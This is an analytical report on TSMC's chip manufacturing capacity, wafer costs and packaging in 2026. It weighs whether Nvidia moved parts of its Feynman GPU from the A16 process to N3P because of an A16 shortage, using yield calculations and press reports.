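Until 2026, TSMC's 3nm process mainly served phones and PCs, and its main customers were Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel. The first version had poor yields and cost too much for the extra density it offered. In 2026, all the main families of AI accelerator moved to 3nm. Nvidia used it for Rubin, Amazon for Trainium3 (on the N3P version) and Google for its TPUs (on N3E). AMD already used 3nm for one accelerator and planned to use it for parts of the next, with 2nm for the compute dies. Nvidia also needed 3nm for its Vera CPU and the chips that connect its processors.

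Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TrendForce's own estimate for 2026 was much lower, at 36% or possibly more, up from 5% in 2025. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reported these figures from the Taiwanese outlet Next Apple. Chiam and colleagues included CPUs and networking chips for AI systems, which may explain part of the difference. Both estimates come from analysts' models, because TSMC does not report output by customer. Both show AI's share rising steeply within a year.

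TSMC's own practice contributed to the shortage. Wei explained in April that the company had historically stopped adding capacity to a process once it reached its target. It has now departed from that practice and is building more 3nm factories. Meanwhile, it is getting more wafers from its existing lines, converting 5nm machines to 3nm, and sharing work among its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. Chiam and colleagues expected 3nm production to exceed 100% of the lines' rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

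Phone makers could also free up some wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimated phone makers' 3nm orders for 2026 at 437,000 wafers, and expected higher memory prices to make phones more expensive and reduce sales. TSMC could then give the unused wafers to designers of AI chips.

However, N3P makes more sense as a fallback for 2028 than it did for 2026. TSMC can convert older lines to 3nm, but it does not mention 2nm among the processes that share capacity this way. The new 3nm factories should be running by 2028. Phone makers and some AI designers will also have moved to 2nm, which frees 3nm wafers and increases demand for the 2nm family. Both N3P and A16 were full in early 2026, but an Nvidia planner looking at these schedules then could reasonably have expected N3P to be easier to get than A16 by Feynman's launch.

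### Packaging

More wafers would not help Nvidia unless TSMC could also package the dies. Hou expected capacity for CoWoS, the side-by-side method, to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, reaching about 19 times its 2022 level. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought CoWoS capacity was still tight but easing. They argued that TSMC had no reason to build more CoWoS capacity than its wafer supply could fill, and that customers could take some packaging work to other companies.

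By July the shortage looked worse. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors who could take on some of the work. TSMC was also short of testing machines.

Feynman's stacked dies will need SoIC, for which Hou forecast growth of more than 90% a year. *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), an August post by a user of the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 that cites unnamed suppliers, said TSMC had raised its SoIC target from 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 to 50,000 by the end of 2027. It gave preparations for Feynman as one reason. The post is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but the increase is consistent with Hou's forecast.

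### TSMC's expansion since March 2026

TSMC raised its spending plans twice after the Feynman stories. In January it planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. In April it expected to reach the high end of that range, and in July it raised the range to $60–64 billion and kept it there in October. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months. That left $19–23 billion for the last quarter, well above the $15.7 billion it spent in its highest-spending quarter so far that year.

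TSMC has not given a spending figure for 2027, but says it will spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. 张 cites 2027 forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion among analysts surveyed by Bloomberg. Equipment supply, as well as money, may limit TSMC's expansion. In July, the company said it foresaw no bottlenecks, but in October it acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply and said it was working with toolmakers well in advance.

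TSMC was building nearly 20 factories in October. Wei described plans for 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, but TSMC has given dates for only some of them.

| Factory | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Two in Hsinchu, three in Kaohsiung | 2nm family | 2026 |
| New factory in Tainan | 3nm | First half of 2027 |
| Second factory in Arizona | 3nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
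| Further factory in Tainan, announced in October 2026 | 3nm | First half of 2028 |
| Second factory in Kumamoto, Japan | 3nm | 2028 |
| Third factory in Arizona | N2 and A16 | End of the decade, according to Culpium |

On these dates, Feynman's A16 dies would have to come from Taiwan at launch. In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, including factories for 2nm and newer processes, but Wei would not commit to a schedule. The four additional 3nm factories should all be in production by the end of 2028.

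TSMC's shipments of 2nm chips are rising quickly from a small base. These chips made up 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, when 3nm chips made up 33%.

A16 was at an earlier stage. In January, Wei had promised volume production in the second half of 2026. In August, DigiTimes and Liberty Times reported that TSMC had finished developing and validating the process and would start volume production in the fourth quarter. That would keep TSMC on schedule, but starting in late 2026 would not guarantee plentiful supply, particularly if Nvidia did not plan to raise its A16 production until the second half of 2027, as EBN News had reported. In his prepared remarks on 15 October, Wei gave production dates for N2, N3 and A14, but did not mention A16.

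## How can a chip be redesigned to use less of a scarce process?

Chip designers already divide processors between newer and older processes, as cnYES reported Nvidia would do with Feynman. AMD launched an AI accelerator in July 2026 that combines 2nm and 3nm dies, and Nvidia's Rubin puts some of its circuits on separate dies. Moving half of a large die to N3P could cut the A16 wafers needed per processor by half or more. But the processor would use more power, be harder to package and take longer to design.

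### How A16 supplies power from the back

On an ordinary chip, the transistors sit on the front of the wafer, under many layers of metal wiring that carry both signals and power. Current therefore reaches the transistors through fine wires with high resistance, and the power lines take up space that signal wires could use.

Resistance lowers the voltage along the way by an amount equal to the current (I) times the resistance (R), which engineers call IR drop. A processor that draws 2,000 watts at an assumed 0.75 volts carries about 2,700 amperes. At that current, a resistance of ten millionths of an ohm lowers the voltage by 27 millivolts, or 3.6%, and turns about 70 watts into heat. To keep the transistors that receive the lowest voltage working, the designer has to run the chip more slowly or raise the voltage everywhere. Phone processors draw far less current over shorter distances, so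 they lose much less.

A16 moves the power wiring to the other side of the transistors. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*, the factory builds the transistors as usual, bonds the wafer face down to a blank carrier wafer, then grinds and polishes the original wafer from behind until only a few micrometres of silicon remain. Finally, it adds thick copper lines for power. TSMC's version, Super Power Rail, connects the power wiring directly to each transistor's source and drain, the terminals that current flows between. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update* describes this as more complex to make than PowerVia, Intel's competing design.

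Large AI chips gain most from back-side power because they have the highest currents and the most crowded wiring. Scotten Jones, an analyst at TechInsights, has heard that designers of high-performance chips want it, while phone chip designers object to its cost (Jones (2025), *IEDM 2025*).

TSMC says A16 offers either 8–10% more speed or 15–20% less power than N2P, and a designer can also take a smaller amount of each. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Feynman GPUs May Use TSMC's Advanced A16 Chip Node* guesses that Nvidia would choose speed, since it has usually pushed power as high as the process allows.

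A16 also fits 7–10% more circuitry into the same area on high-end AI processors. Its transistors are much the same as N2P's, so this gain comes mainly from wiring space that power lines no longer occupy. TSMC's engineers measured up to 10% higher density on an Arm processor core, according to a paper preview from the VLSI Symposium (2026). GPUs are wired differently from CPU cores, so Nvidia's gain could be higher or lower. All these figures come from TSMC. Mujtaba, in *TSMC's A16 '1.6nm' Node Promises 10% Speed Boost or 20% Power Cut*, doesn't expect A16 products before 2027 or 2028.

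### Which parts of a processor gain most

A newer process shrinks some kinds of circuitry much more than others, which gives the designer a reason to divide the processor.

| Part | What it does | Gain from a newer process |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units | Multiply and add numbers | Large, in both area and power |
| Cache | Keeps data close to the arithmetic units | Moderate |
| Memory controllers and input/output | Exchange data with HBM and other chips | Small |
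| Internal links | Carry data between the other parts | Mixed, because long wires improve less than transistors |

TSMC's figures show that logic shrinks more than memory and analog circuits in the move from N3E to N2P. Logic becomes 1.2 times as dense, but a typical chip becomes only 1.15 times as dense. TSMC's typical chip is 50% logic, 30% SRAM (the memory used for cache) and 20% analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware. If those are shares of the area on N3E, the logic shrinks from 50% of the original chip's area to 42%, and everything else shrinks from 50% to 45%, which makes the memory and analog circuits only about 1.1 times as dense.

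Input/output circuits shrink least on a newer process because they have to drive signals across a package or along a cable. Their size depends on the voltages and currents needed to do this, which finer printing doesn't change. Leaving them on an older process therefore takes up little extra area.

Arithmetic units also produce most of the heat. According to *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration*, a 2026 paper on packages that draw several kilowatts, compute units are expected to generate the vast majority of the heat in stacked systems. A16's power saving is therefore most useful in these units, which makes them the strongest candidates for what cnYES called the "most critical" parts.

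### How AMD splits a processor between two processes

Chiplets placed side by side connect along their edges, so edge length limits the number of wires between them. Stacked dies can connect across their whole faces, which allows many more connections over much shorter distances.

Rubin uses the side-by-side arrangement. Nvidia describes two compute dies, each about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, joined by a fast link. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia also moved much of the input/output circuitry into separate chiplets, which may already use an older process. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* relayed a claim from the financial analyst Dan Nystedt that the compute dies would use N3P and the input/output die a 5nm process.

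AMD's MI455X, the main accelerator in its MI400 series, is a closer precedent for the reported Feynman plan. AMD gives its launch date as 23 July 2026 and lists both 2nm and 3nm processes in its specifications. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes how AMD divides the work:

| Dies | Contents | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Eight compute dies | Arithmetic units | N2 |
| Two base dies, each under four compute dies | Shared cache, memory controllers, internal network | N3P |
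| Input/output dies beside the base dies | Links to CPUs and other accelerators | N3P |

Tom's Hardware reports that AMD attaches the compute dies by hybrid bonding, which joins the metal contacts of two dies directly, without solder. The base dies hold a total of 192 MB of cache in 1 MB blocks, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X*.

ServeTheHome lists wafer availability among AMD's reasons for mixing processes, along with performance and cost. Mixing processes lets AMD use its scarce N2 wafers for the circuits that benefit most. A defect in a small die also wastes less silicon than a defect in a large one. AMD says chiplets let it optimise compute, memory, cache and input/output independently.

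The base dies still need a fairly advanced process. AMD made the previous generation's on N6, a 7nm-class process, then skipped the 5nm family and moved to N3P. The base dies now carry heavy traffic between the compute dies and memory, so a designer can't move them to just any older process with spare capacity.

The MI455X shows that a stack of 2nm and 3nm dies can work as a commercial product. It is weaker evidence that a company can switch to such a stack late in a design, because AMD has stacked compute dies on base dies since its MI300 generation and designed the MI455X around the same idea. The MI455X's compute dies are also powered from the front, so it doesn't show how a die powered from the back behaves in a stack.

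### How many A16 wafers a split could save

Suppose a designer starts with one 800 mm² die on A16, then divides it into a 400 mm² compute die on A16 and a 400 mm² die on N3P. Assume 300 mm wafers, an average of 0.1 defects per square centimetre on both processes, and that one defect ruins a die. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

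Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The share of dies without a defect is e^(−AD), as before, with the area A in square centimetres and D equal to 0.1.

| | One 800 mm² A16 die | 400 mm² A16 die | 400 mm² N3P die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 65 | 143 | 143 |
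| Share without a defect | 45% | 67% | 67% |
| Good dies per wafer | 29 | 96 | 96 |
| Wafers for 1,000 processors | 34 | 10 | 10 |

Each A16 wafer would supply 3.3 times as many processors. Halving the die area accounts for a factor of 2. Smaller dies also waste less space at the wafer's edge, which adds a factor of 1.1, and a smaller share of them contain a defect, which adds a factor of 1.5.

The assumed defect rate is plausible for a large chip on a mature process. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that 40–70% of Blackwell's dies of about 800 mm² work, with 60% most likely. A16 is newer and has more steps, so it may start with more defects, which would increase the advantage of small dies. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that N2 had fewer defects than 3nm, 5nm and 7nm did at the same stage, but the comparison doesn't cover the steps A16 adds on the back of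 the wafer.

The real saving would still be smaller, because spare circuits let designers sell many dies with defects. Chu and colleagues note that Nvidia's Vera CPU has 91 cores on the die but uses only 88. In the extreme case, where every die could be sold despite its defects, splitting the chip would no longer give a yield advantage, and each A16 wafer would supply 2.2 times as many processors. If the extra bonding step then ruined one processor in ten, the factor would fall to 2.0.

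The N3P die would also be larger than 400 mm². TSMC's figures imply that a typical chip is 1.23 to 1.27 times as dense on A16 as on N3E, so circuits that occupied 400 mm² on A16 could need up to about 500 mm² on N3P. Cache and input/output circuits would grow less. With a 500 mm² die, 1,000 processors would need about 15 N3P wafers under the original assumptions, but 24 fewer A16 wafers.

The exchange looks worse if Nvidia can sell every die and bonding ruins a tenth of the processors. Nvidia would then need ten N3P wafers per 1,000 processors to save fewer than eight A16 wafers. That could still be worthwhile if N3P capacity was easier to get by 2028, but it would have helped little while both processes were fully booked.

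Both calculations start from a single die with everything on A16. If Nvidia had already planned to put Feynman's input/output on separate dies, as it did for Rubin, part of the saving would not come from the redesign. Nvidia could also use the freed A16 area for more arithmetic units, which would make each accelerator faster but save fewer wafers.

### What the wafers cost

Most published wafer prices come from unnamed people, and the same few numbers circulate widely. The Commercial Times gave prices of more than $30,000 per wafer for Nvidia's back-powered wafers and nearly $27,000 for Apple's 2nm ones. TrendForce credits these figures to "industry sources". A translation posted on SemiWiki credits them to unnamed semiconductor analysts and mistakenly gives them as prices per chip.

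The evidence for the much higher figure of $45,000 is even weaker. Tom's Hardware traced it to a China Times report about processes "more advanced" than 2nm, which didn't name A16. Tom's Hardware inferred that the report meant A16, since it was too early to discuss prices for later processes, and advised readers to treat the number with caution.

Estimates of the price of a 3nm wafer also differ. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) compares an EE Times figure of about $20,000 with $25,000–27,000 from supply-chain sources cited by Investor.com. Jones, one of the few named analysts to give a figure, used TSMC's accounts to check a TechInsights cost model and concluded that large customers paid thousands of dollars less than $20,000. Some of his clients had insisted before production began that the price would be $20,000 to $25,000.

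| Process | Price per wafer | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4nm | $17,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 3nm | Well under $20,000 | Jones, for large orders, early 2025 |
| 3nm | $25,000–27,000 | Unnamed suppliers, via TrendForce |
| 2nm | Under $30,000 | Jones, early 2025 |
| 2nm | About $30,000 | Unnamed suppliers, via TrendForce |
| A16 | More than $30,000 | Unnamed sources, via TrendForce |
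| A16 (inferred) | Up to $45,000 | Rumour in China Times, via Tom's Hardware |

*What the Back of a Wafer Tells Us* (2026), a commentary published under the name "Jason with his AI analysts", cites an estimate by the bank BNP Paribas that moving from N3P to A16 would add $300–400 to the cost of each compute die. With 29 good dies per wafer, this implies that an A16 wafer costs roughly $9,000–12,000 more than an N3P wafer. That is compatible with prices of about $20,000 for N3P and $30,000 for A16, though the bank may have assumed a different yield.

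At those two prices, the 800 mm² A16 die in the example costs about $1,030, and the two 400 mm² dies together cost about $520 before packaging. A larger N3P die would raise the pair's cost to around $600. Using an older process for circuits that barely shrink on a newer one also avoids paying A16 prices for them. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026), an analyst at Creative Strategies, estimates that the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI die rises from about $5.40 on 5nm to about $11 on A16. He is more confident about the upward trend than about the exact figures.

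Even so, a shortage gives Nvidia a stronger reason to split the design than wafer prices do. The same commentary puts the average price of a Blackwell GPU at $30,000–35,000. If an A16 wafer provided 29 good dies and Nvidia sold them at $30,000 a pair, the wafer would bring in more than $400,000. Nvidia would therefore lose far more in sales by going without a wafer than it would pay for one, even at the highest rumoured price.

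### What a split costs in power, delay and heat

Circuits moved to N3P use more power than they would on A16. TSMC says that N2P uses 36% less power than N3E, and that A16 uses 15–20% less than N2P, so a circuit on N3E would need 1.8 to 2 times as much power as on A16. If the parts that Nvidia moved would have used a fifth of the processor's power on A16, moving them would raise the total by 17–19%. If they would have used half, the total would rise by 42–48%. The real increase should be smaller, because N3P is more efficient than N3E, and cache and input/output may not follow TSMC's benchmark. A designer would still have reason to avoid moving arithmetic units.

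Sending data between dies takes power too. If a side-by-side link uses half a picojoule (half a trillionth of a joule) per bit, moving 10 terabytes per second across it would take 40 watts. Stacked dies need less because the wires are much shorter. Each crossing also adds a delay, since the signal passes through extra circuits at both ends. GPUs can hide some of this delay by switching to other work while they wait, but a chain of small steps, each needing the result of the last, will slow down.

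Heat is harder to manage in a stack. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design*, a 2025 paper, finds that at the same power density, the peak temperature is about 50°C higher in the thinned layers of a stacked design than in a flat one. Placing the compute dies on top puts them next to the cooler, which helps, but their power then has to come up through the base die.

Back-side power makes the heat problem worse. An ordinary die has a thick layer of silicon that spreads heat sideways before it reaches the cooler. On A16, TSMC grinds away most of that silicon and puts wiring on both sides of the transistors. A 2025 study of stacked chiplets, *Thermal Implications of Non-Uniform Power in BSPDN-Enabled 2.5D/3D Chiplet-based Systems-in-Package*, found that hot spots can get hotter with back-side power than with front-side power when work is concentrated in a small area. Nvidia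 may therefore have to limit the chip's speed and give up part of the gain it chose A16 for.

A split also moves some of the risk from making the dies to joining them. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of Blackwell packages work after assembly. Each failure wastes the package's processor dies and HBM, and the HBM may be worth more than the die that caused the problem. The manufacturer can test dies before bonding to avoid joining a good one to a bad one, but it can't rule out faults in the bonds. More bonding also increases demand for advanced packaging, which TSMC was already struggling to supply.

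Splitting a chip into several dies adds to development costs because each new die needs its own layout, masks and testing. The China Times report put the cost of developing one 2nm chip at about $725 million, but Tom's Hardware thought this probably covered a whole platform with several chips.

### How late Nvidia could change Feynman

Rubin gives a rough idea of the schedule. Tom's Hardware found from markings on Rubin samples that they were packaged in Taiwan in late September 2025. Making and packaging chips takes four to six months, so Nvidia had probably sent the layouts to TSMC by spring 2025. Nvidia expected the first production shipments between August 2026 and January 2027, about 15 to 20 months after tape-out.

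If Feynman follows the same pattern and ships between August and December 2028, it would tape out between the end of 2026 and September 2027. Feynman could need longer, because Rubin used a process that TSMC already had in volume production, while Feynman would combine a new process with stacked GPU dies.

Nvidia would have to decide on a split well before tape-out. It doesn't publish how long it takes to lay out and check the affected dies again, but assuming a year, the deadline would have been between the end of 2025 and September 2026. A change in March 2026 was therefore possible for a launch late in 2028, but might have been too late for one in August.

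The difficulty of a redesign depends as much on what Nvidia changes as on when. If the input/output was already on its own die, Nvidia could move it to N3P without changing its connections to the other dies. It could also reuse some circuits from Rubin and Vera, which already work on N3P. Moving cache out of a compute die would be much harder, because engineers would have to rearrange both dies and line up thousands of connections between them. After tape-out, either move would require new masks and another round of samples.

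N2P would be an easier fallback than N3P for the compute dies. Ken Wang, a TSMC director, said at a company forum that moving a logic layout from N2P to A16 was "quite straightforward", because most of the patterns are the same. Going the other way should be similar, though engineers would have to redesign the power network and find room for it on the front of the wafer. The chip would lose A16's gains in speed or power. N2P would help only if TSMC was short of equipment for the back of the wafer. If the whole 2nm family was full, as the Economic Daily News reported, Nvidia would have had to move parts of Feynman to an older family such as 3nm, which is what cnYES described.

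## Did Nvidia redesign Feynman?

Feynman will probably combine A16 with an older process, but Nvidia seems to have planned something like this before the March 2026 reports. Since then, Nvidia has kept 2028 as the launch year, and the press still expects A16. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC has said which process any Feynman die will use, so all the evidence for or against a redesign is indirect.

### Three readings of the March reports

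cnYES reported that Nvidia would move parts of Feynman to N3P because it could not get enough A16 capacity. If that is accurate, Nvidia had designed those parts for A16 and abandoned that design. Alternatively, Nvidia may have chosen N3P for those parts from the start, and a supplier, a journalist or someone in between mistook the plan for a change. The N3P claim may also be wrong, since cnYES cited only "industry reports".

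| | Forced change | Planned mix | Mistaken report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | A design with more dies on A16 | A design that already divides the GPU between processes | No plan to use N3P |
| After March 2026 | Possibly a delay, lower performance targets or news of fresh layouts | No disruption | No disruption, and no further mention of N3P |
| The finished product | A16 and N3P | A16 and N3P | No N3P |

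A forced change and a planned mix would lead to the same chip, because they differ only in what Nvidia intended before March 2026. Even identifying every die in a Feynman package in 2028 wouldn't show which had happened.

A shortage of A16 wafers could have influenced Feynman's original design without causing a redesign. TSMC discusses capacity with its customers at least two to three years ahead, so Nvidia's engineers may have expected the shortage when they first divided up the GPU.

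It is also unclear what Malik means by the most critical parts of Nvidia's "Feynman chips". "Parts" could mean dies within the GPU or whole chips within the platform, which also includes the Rosa CPU, the LP40 and several networking chips. If cnYES's sources meant that the GPU would use A16 and some networking chips N3P, they were describing something Nvidia already does. In a press release of 17 November, Nvidia said that its Vera Rubin racks and Vera CPUs use both 5nm and 3nm technologies from TSMC.

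### What Nvidia had already decided

On 16 March, six days before the cnYES story, Nvidia announced that it would stack Feynman's GPU dies. It must therefore have decided on stacked dies before anyone reported a shortage of A16 for Feynman.

Stacked dies can all use the same process, but cache and memory controllers gain less from a newer process than compute does, which is a good reason to make them on an older one. AMD's MI455X does this, stacking N2 compute dies on N3P dies that hold the cache and memory controllers. If Nvidia's lower dies have similar contents, Nvidia would have had reason to put them on N3P even with plenty of A16 capacity.

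This is the best evidence for a planned mix, but Nvidia didn't name a process for either layer. It might originally have chosen A16 or N2P for the lower dies and then fallen back on N3P. Engineers would have had to lay out those dies again, but the basic division of the GPU could have stayed the same. That would fit Malik's word "tweak" much better than the "complete rethinking" some websites described.

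Rubin provides weaker support. Nvidia's statement about 5nm and 3nm covers whole racks, which contain many kinds of chip, so it doesn't prove that one GPU package uses both processes. The statement is consistent with the rumour that Rubin's compute dies use N3P and its input/output dies use 5nm.

### The June note on larger packages

On 11 June, the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo wrote that TSMC would start mass production with a new packaging method, CoPoS, in the second half of 2028. Zafar (2026) explains in *NVIDIA's Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier* that a CoWoS package has a silicon layer, called an interposer, which carries signals between the processor and its memory. The area that a lithography machine can expose at once limits the interposer's size. CoPoS has no interposer and uses large panels instead of round wafers, so TSMC can make bigger packages.

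Kuo expects CoPoS to improve the economics of packages more than 9.5 times as large as a single exposure. One exposure covers about 858 mm², so the threshold is around 8,150 mm², or a square about 9 cm across. Only five such squares fit on a round 300 mm wafer, leaving about 42% of its area unused, while CoPoS's rectangular panels waste less.

It is unclear whether Kuo connected CoPoS with Feynman. Zafar reports that Kuo named Feynman as a possible first user, whereas TechNews' *輝達 Feynman 晶片有望搶頭香* (2026) attributes the connection to market talk. Even if the connection is right, the size of a package shows how much silicon and memory Nvidia wants to put together, not which process the dies use, so it doesn't favour any of the three readings.

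The note is more useful on timing. If CoPoS enters mass production only in the second half of 2028, making Feynman's launch depend on it would be a considerable risk for Nvidia. Nvidia could launch Feynman with CoWoS and adopt CoPoS for later versions. If Feynman relies on CoPoS from the start, packaging could delay it even with enough A16 wafers, so a late launch would not prove that Nvidia had to redesign the GPU.

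### The July reports about Rosa

The next reports were about Feynman's CPU, Rosa. On 9 July, Commercial Times wrote that Rosa might use TSMC's 2nm process and perhaps A16. It expected Rosa to reach data centres with Feynman in 2028 and consumer PCs in 2030, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *消息称英伟达Rosa CPU采用台积电A16工艺，搭配背面供电技术* (2026). The headline mentions only A16, but the article presents it as less certain than 2nm.

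If Rosa uses A16, a forced change is less likely. If Nvidia had been so short of A16 in March that it had to move parts of its main GPU to N3P, it would probably not have chosen A16 for a CPU by July unless its supply had improved. Rosa on an ordinary 2nm process would be consistent with all three readings. The newspaper's sources did not commit to A16, so the report is only weak evidence against a forced change.

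A detail in the same article makes an A16 shortage more plausible. Factories polish a wafer flat many times as they build it up. Unnamed industry sources told Commercial Times that 2nm needs more than twice as many polishing steps as 7nm, and that back-side power increases the need for polishing by another 15–20%. If polishing machines limited a factory's output, it could make 13–17% fewer A16 wafers than ordinary 2nm wafers with the same machines. A16 capacity could then fall short even where TSMC had planned enough equipment for N2. This explains how a shortage could arise, but doesn't show that Nvidia changed Feynman because of one.

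### The August report about A16 and stacking

On 14 August, DigiTimes reported that Nvidia was shifting engineers and suppliers to Feynman while Rubin was still entering mass production. Its industry sources expected Feynman to use A16 and to rely more on SoIC stacking. They also expected custom HBM and co-packaged optics, which put optical links in the same package as the processor, according to IT之家's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026). Neither Nvidia nor TSMC immediately answered a request for comment from the financial news site Benzinga (*Nvidia's Next-Gen Feynman AI Platform Is Ramping Up*, 2026).

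This doesn't necessarily contradict the cnYES story, because a journalist could truthfully write that Feynman "uses A16" even if only its compute dies were made on that process. Similarly, AMD's MI455X can be described as using 2nm, even though its base and input/output dies are made on N3P.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen 'Feynman' GPUs to be built with TSMC's 1.6 nm A16* says that Nvidia will skip N2 and go straight to A16, which readers could take to mean that the whole GPU uses A16. The article doesn't discuss the dies individually, and it says neither company has confirmed the report.

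The English and Chinese accounts of the DigiTimes story don't mention a redesign or N3P as part of Feynman. That is mild evidence that cnYES was mistaken, because a reporter who knew about a split between A16 and N3P would probably have included it. But the reporter might not have known, or might have left it out of a story about packaging. DigiTimes had already linked Feynman with A16 in 2025, so its sources in August may also have been repeating an old expectation.

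DigiTimes also reported that TSMC was speeding up work on two packaging plants, AP7 in Chiayi and AP8 in the Southern Taiwan Science Park. 凤凰网 gives the earlier plans for SoIC in a post that closely matches the DigiTimes story:

| Date | SoIC capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| During 2026 (earlier plan) | 10,000–15,000 |
| End of 2026 (earlier plan) | 20,000 |
| End of 2027 (new plan) | 50,000 |

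The last two figures are a year apart, so part of the increase is ordinary growth. If TSMC reached 20,000 by the end of 2026 and then grew at the 90% a year that Cliff Hou forecast in April, it would have 38,000 a year later. The new target is about 12,000 higher. The post attributes the increase to demand from Nvidia, AMD and other customers, and to an earlier start for Feynman's production.

More SoIC stacking capacity at TSMC is equally consistent with a GPU that has A16 dies on top of N3P dies and with a stack made entirely on A16. Nvidia had announced the stacking before the March reports, so TSMC would have needed more SoIC capacity whether or not Nvidia changed its choice of process.

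The claim about an earlier start is more informative. A redesign forced on Nvidia in March would tend to delay production, because engineers would have to lay out and check the affected dies again. In August, however, suppliers said Feynman was moving faster. They still expected it in the second half of 2028, and Nvidia has never publicly given a date more precise than the year. "Earlier" may mean only that suppliers had begun preparing sooner than they expected. The claim counts against a disruptive redesign, but a small change to the lower dies could have fitted into the schedule.

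### What the companies said in November

Nvidia published its results for the third quarter of fiscal 2027 on 17 November. In the release, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and then also interim chief executive, said "our roadmap is on track". Feynman was still due in 2028, after Rubin Ultra in 2027, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

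That makes a long delay unlikely, but it reveals little about the design. Nvidia's roadmap doesn't specify a manufacturing process for Feynman, so the company could have moved half of the GPU's silicon to N3P and still truthfully said that the roadmap was on track.

An episode in July shows how limited such assurances are. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis report that Kyber, the new rack for Rubin Ultra, would slip from 2027 to 2028 because of problems with a large circuit board inside it. Nvidia responded that "our roadmap is intact". But according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026), Huang didn't address the reported delay. If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia will be introducing a difficult new rack in the same year as Feynman, which is another possible cause of delay, unrelated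 to A16.

By November, Nvidia had also arranged supplies much further ahead. In February, Kress had spoken of shipments extending into 2027. According to Kerravala, she said on the November call that supply agreements ran through the end of the decade and that TSMC's leaders had visited Nvidia's offices that week. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion. These figures don't show how many A16 wafers Nvidia has secured, because the agreements also cover many other components.

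One agreement does match Feynman's schedule. Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates that chip packages are mounted on, plans to expand its capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. It expects to begin production in the second half of 2027 and to have the additional capacity by the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia didn't link the expansion to Feynman in its announcement, but the plan suggests that Nvidia is preparing for high volumes around the time Feynman is due.

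TSMC said at a forum in Munich in late November that its A16 process was ready for production in 2026, according to a ComputerBase report relayed by 凤凰网. Volume production would start around the end of the year, in line with customers' product plans, and the first chip would follow about a year later. A16 is therefore roughly on the schedule TSMC gave in January, so a delay to the process itself is not a likely reason for Nvidia to have changed Feynman.

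The first A16 chip would then appear in late 2027, well before the second half of 2028. If Nvidia is still the only A16 customer, TSMC may be referring to early Feynman dies, which Nvidia would have to package, test and stockpile before launch. Otherwise, another company's A16 product may come first.

ComputerBase also reported that most customers would stay on N2P, then move to N2U (the last refinement of 2nm) and then to A14. This supports the earlier reports that few companies want A16.

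### Which reading fits best

The evidence best fits a planned mix of process nodes. Before the March reports, Nvidia had already decided to stack the GPU's dies, and AMD had already designed a similar stack with N3P in its lower layer. Nothing Nvidia or its suppliers said afterwards suggests a disruption. The press would have needed to make only a small mistake, since a supplier who learned that only some of Feynman's dies would use A16, and who knew that capacity was tight, could easily have assumed that the shortage was the reason.

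The main argument for a forced change is that the shortage was real. TSMC confirmed that its capacity was tight, and cnYES gave a lack of A16 capacity as the cause of the change. March 2026 was also early enough for Nvidia to change some dies and still launch in late 2028. A redesign that went well might leave no public trace, so the lack of visible disruption doesn't rule one out. But only the March reports support the claim that Nvidia changed its plans.

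The cnYES report could be mistaken. The engineering case for N3P makes the story believable, but an analyst or supplier could have used the same reasoning to guess the split without knowing anything about Nvidia's design. N3P does not appear in later reports, which is consistent with a guess.

A reasonable estimate is about 55% for a planned mix, 25% for a forced change and 20% for a mistaken report. These are judgements, and one well-sourced article could change them considerably. Feynman's GPU package is much more likely, perhaps 90%, to contain dies from at least two processes. That could be true even if cnYES was wrong about N3P, since Nvidia could combine A16 with N2P or 5nm, or use dies from another foundry. In July, Mujtaba (2026) reported in *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* that Intel was close to winning some of the work.

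### What would settle the question

Readers could check the N3P claim directly if Nvidia listed the process for each Feynman die, as AMD did for the MI455X. Nvidia could do this at launch or earlier, at a technical conference. If it doesn't, specialists can cut open a finished package and examine the transistors, which look different on 3nm and 2nm. A GPU with no N3P dies would mean either cnYES was wrong or Nvidia had changed its plans again.

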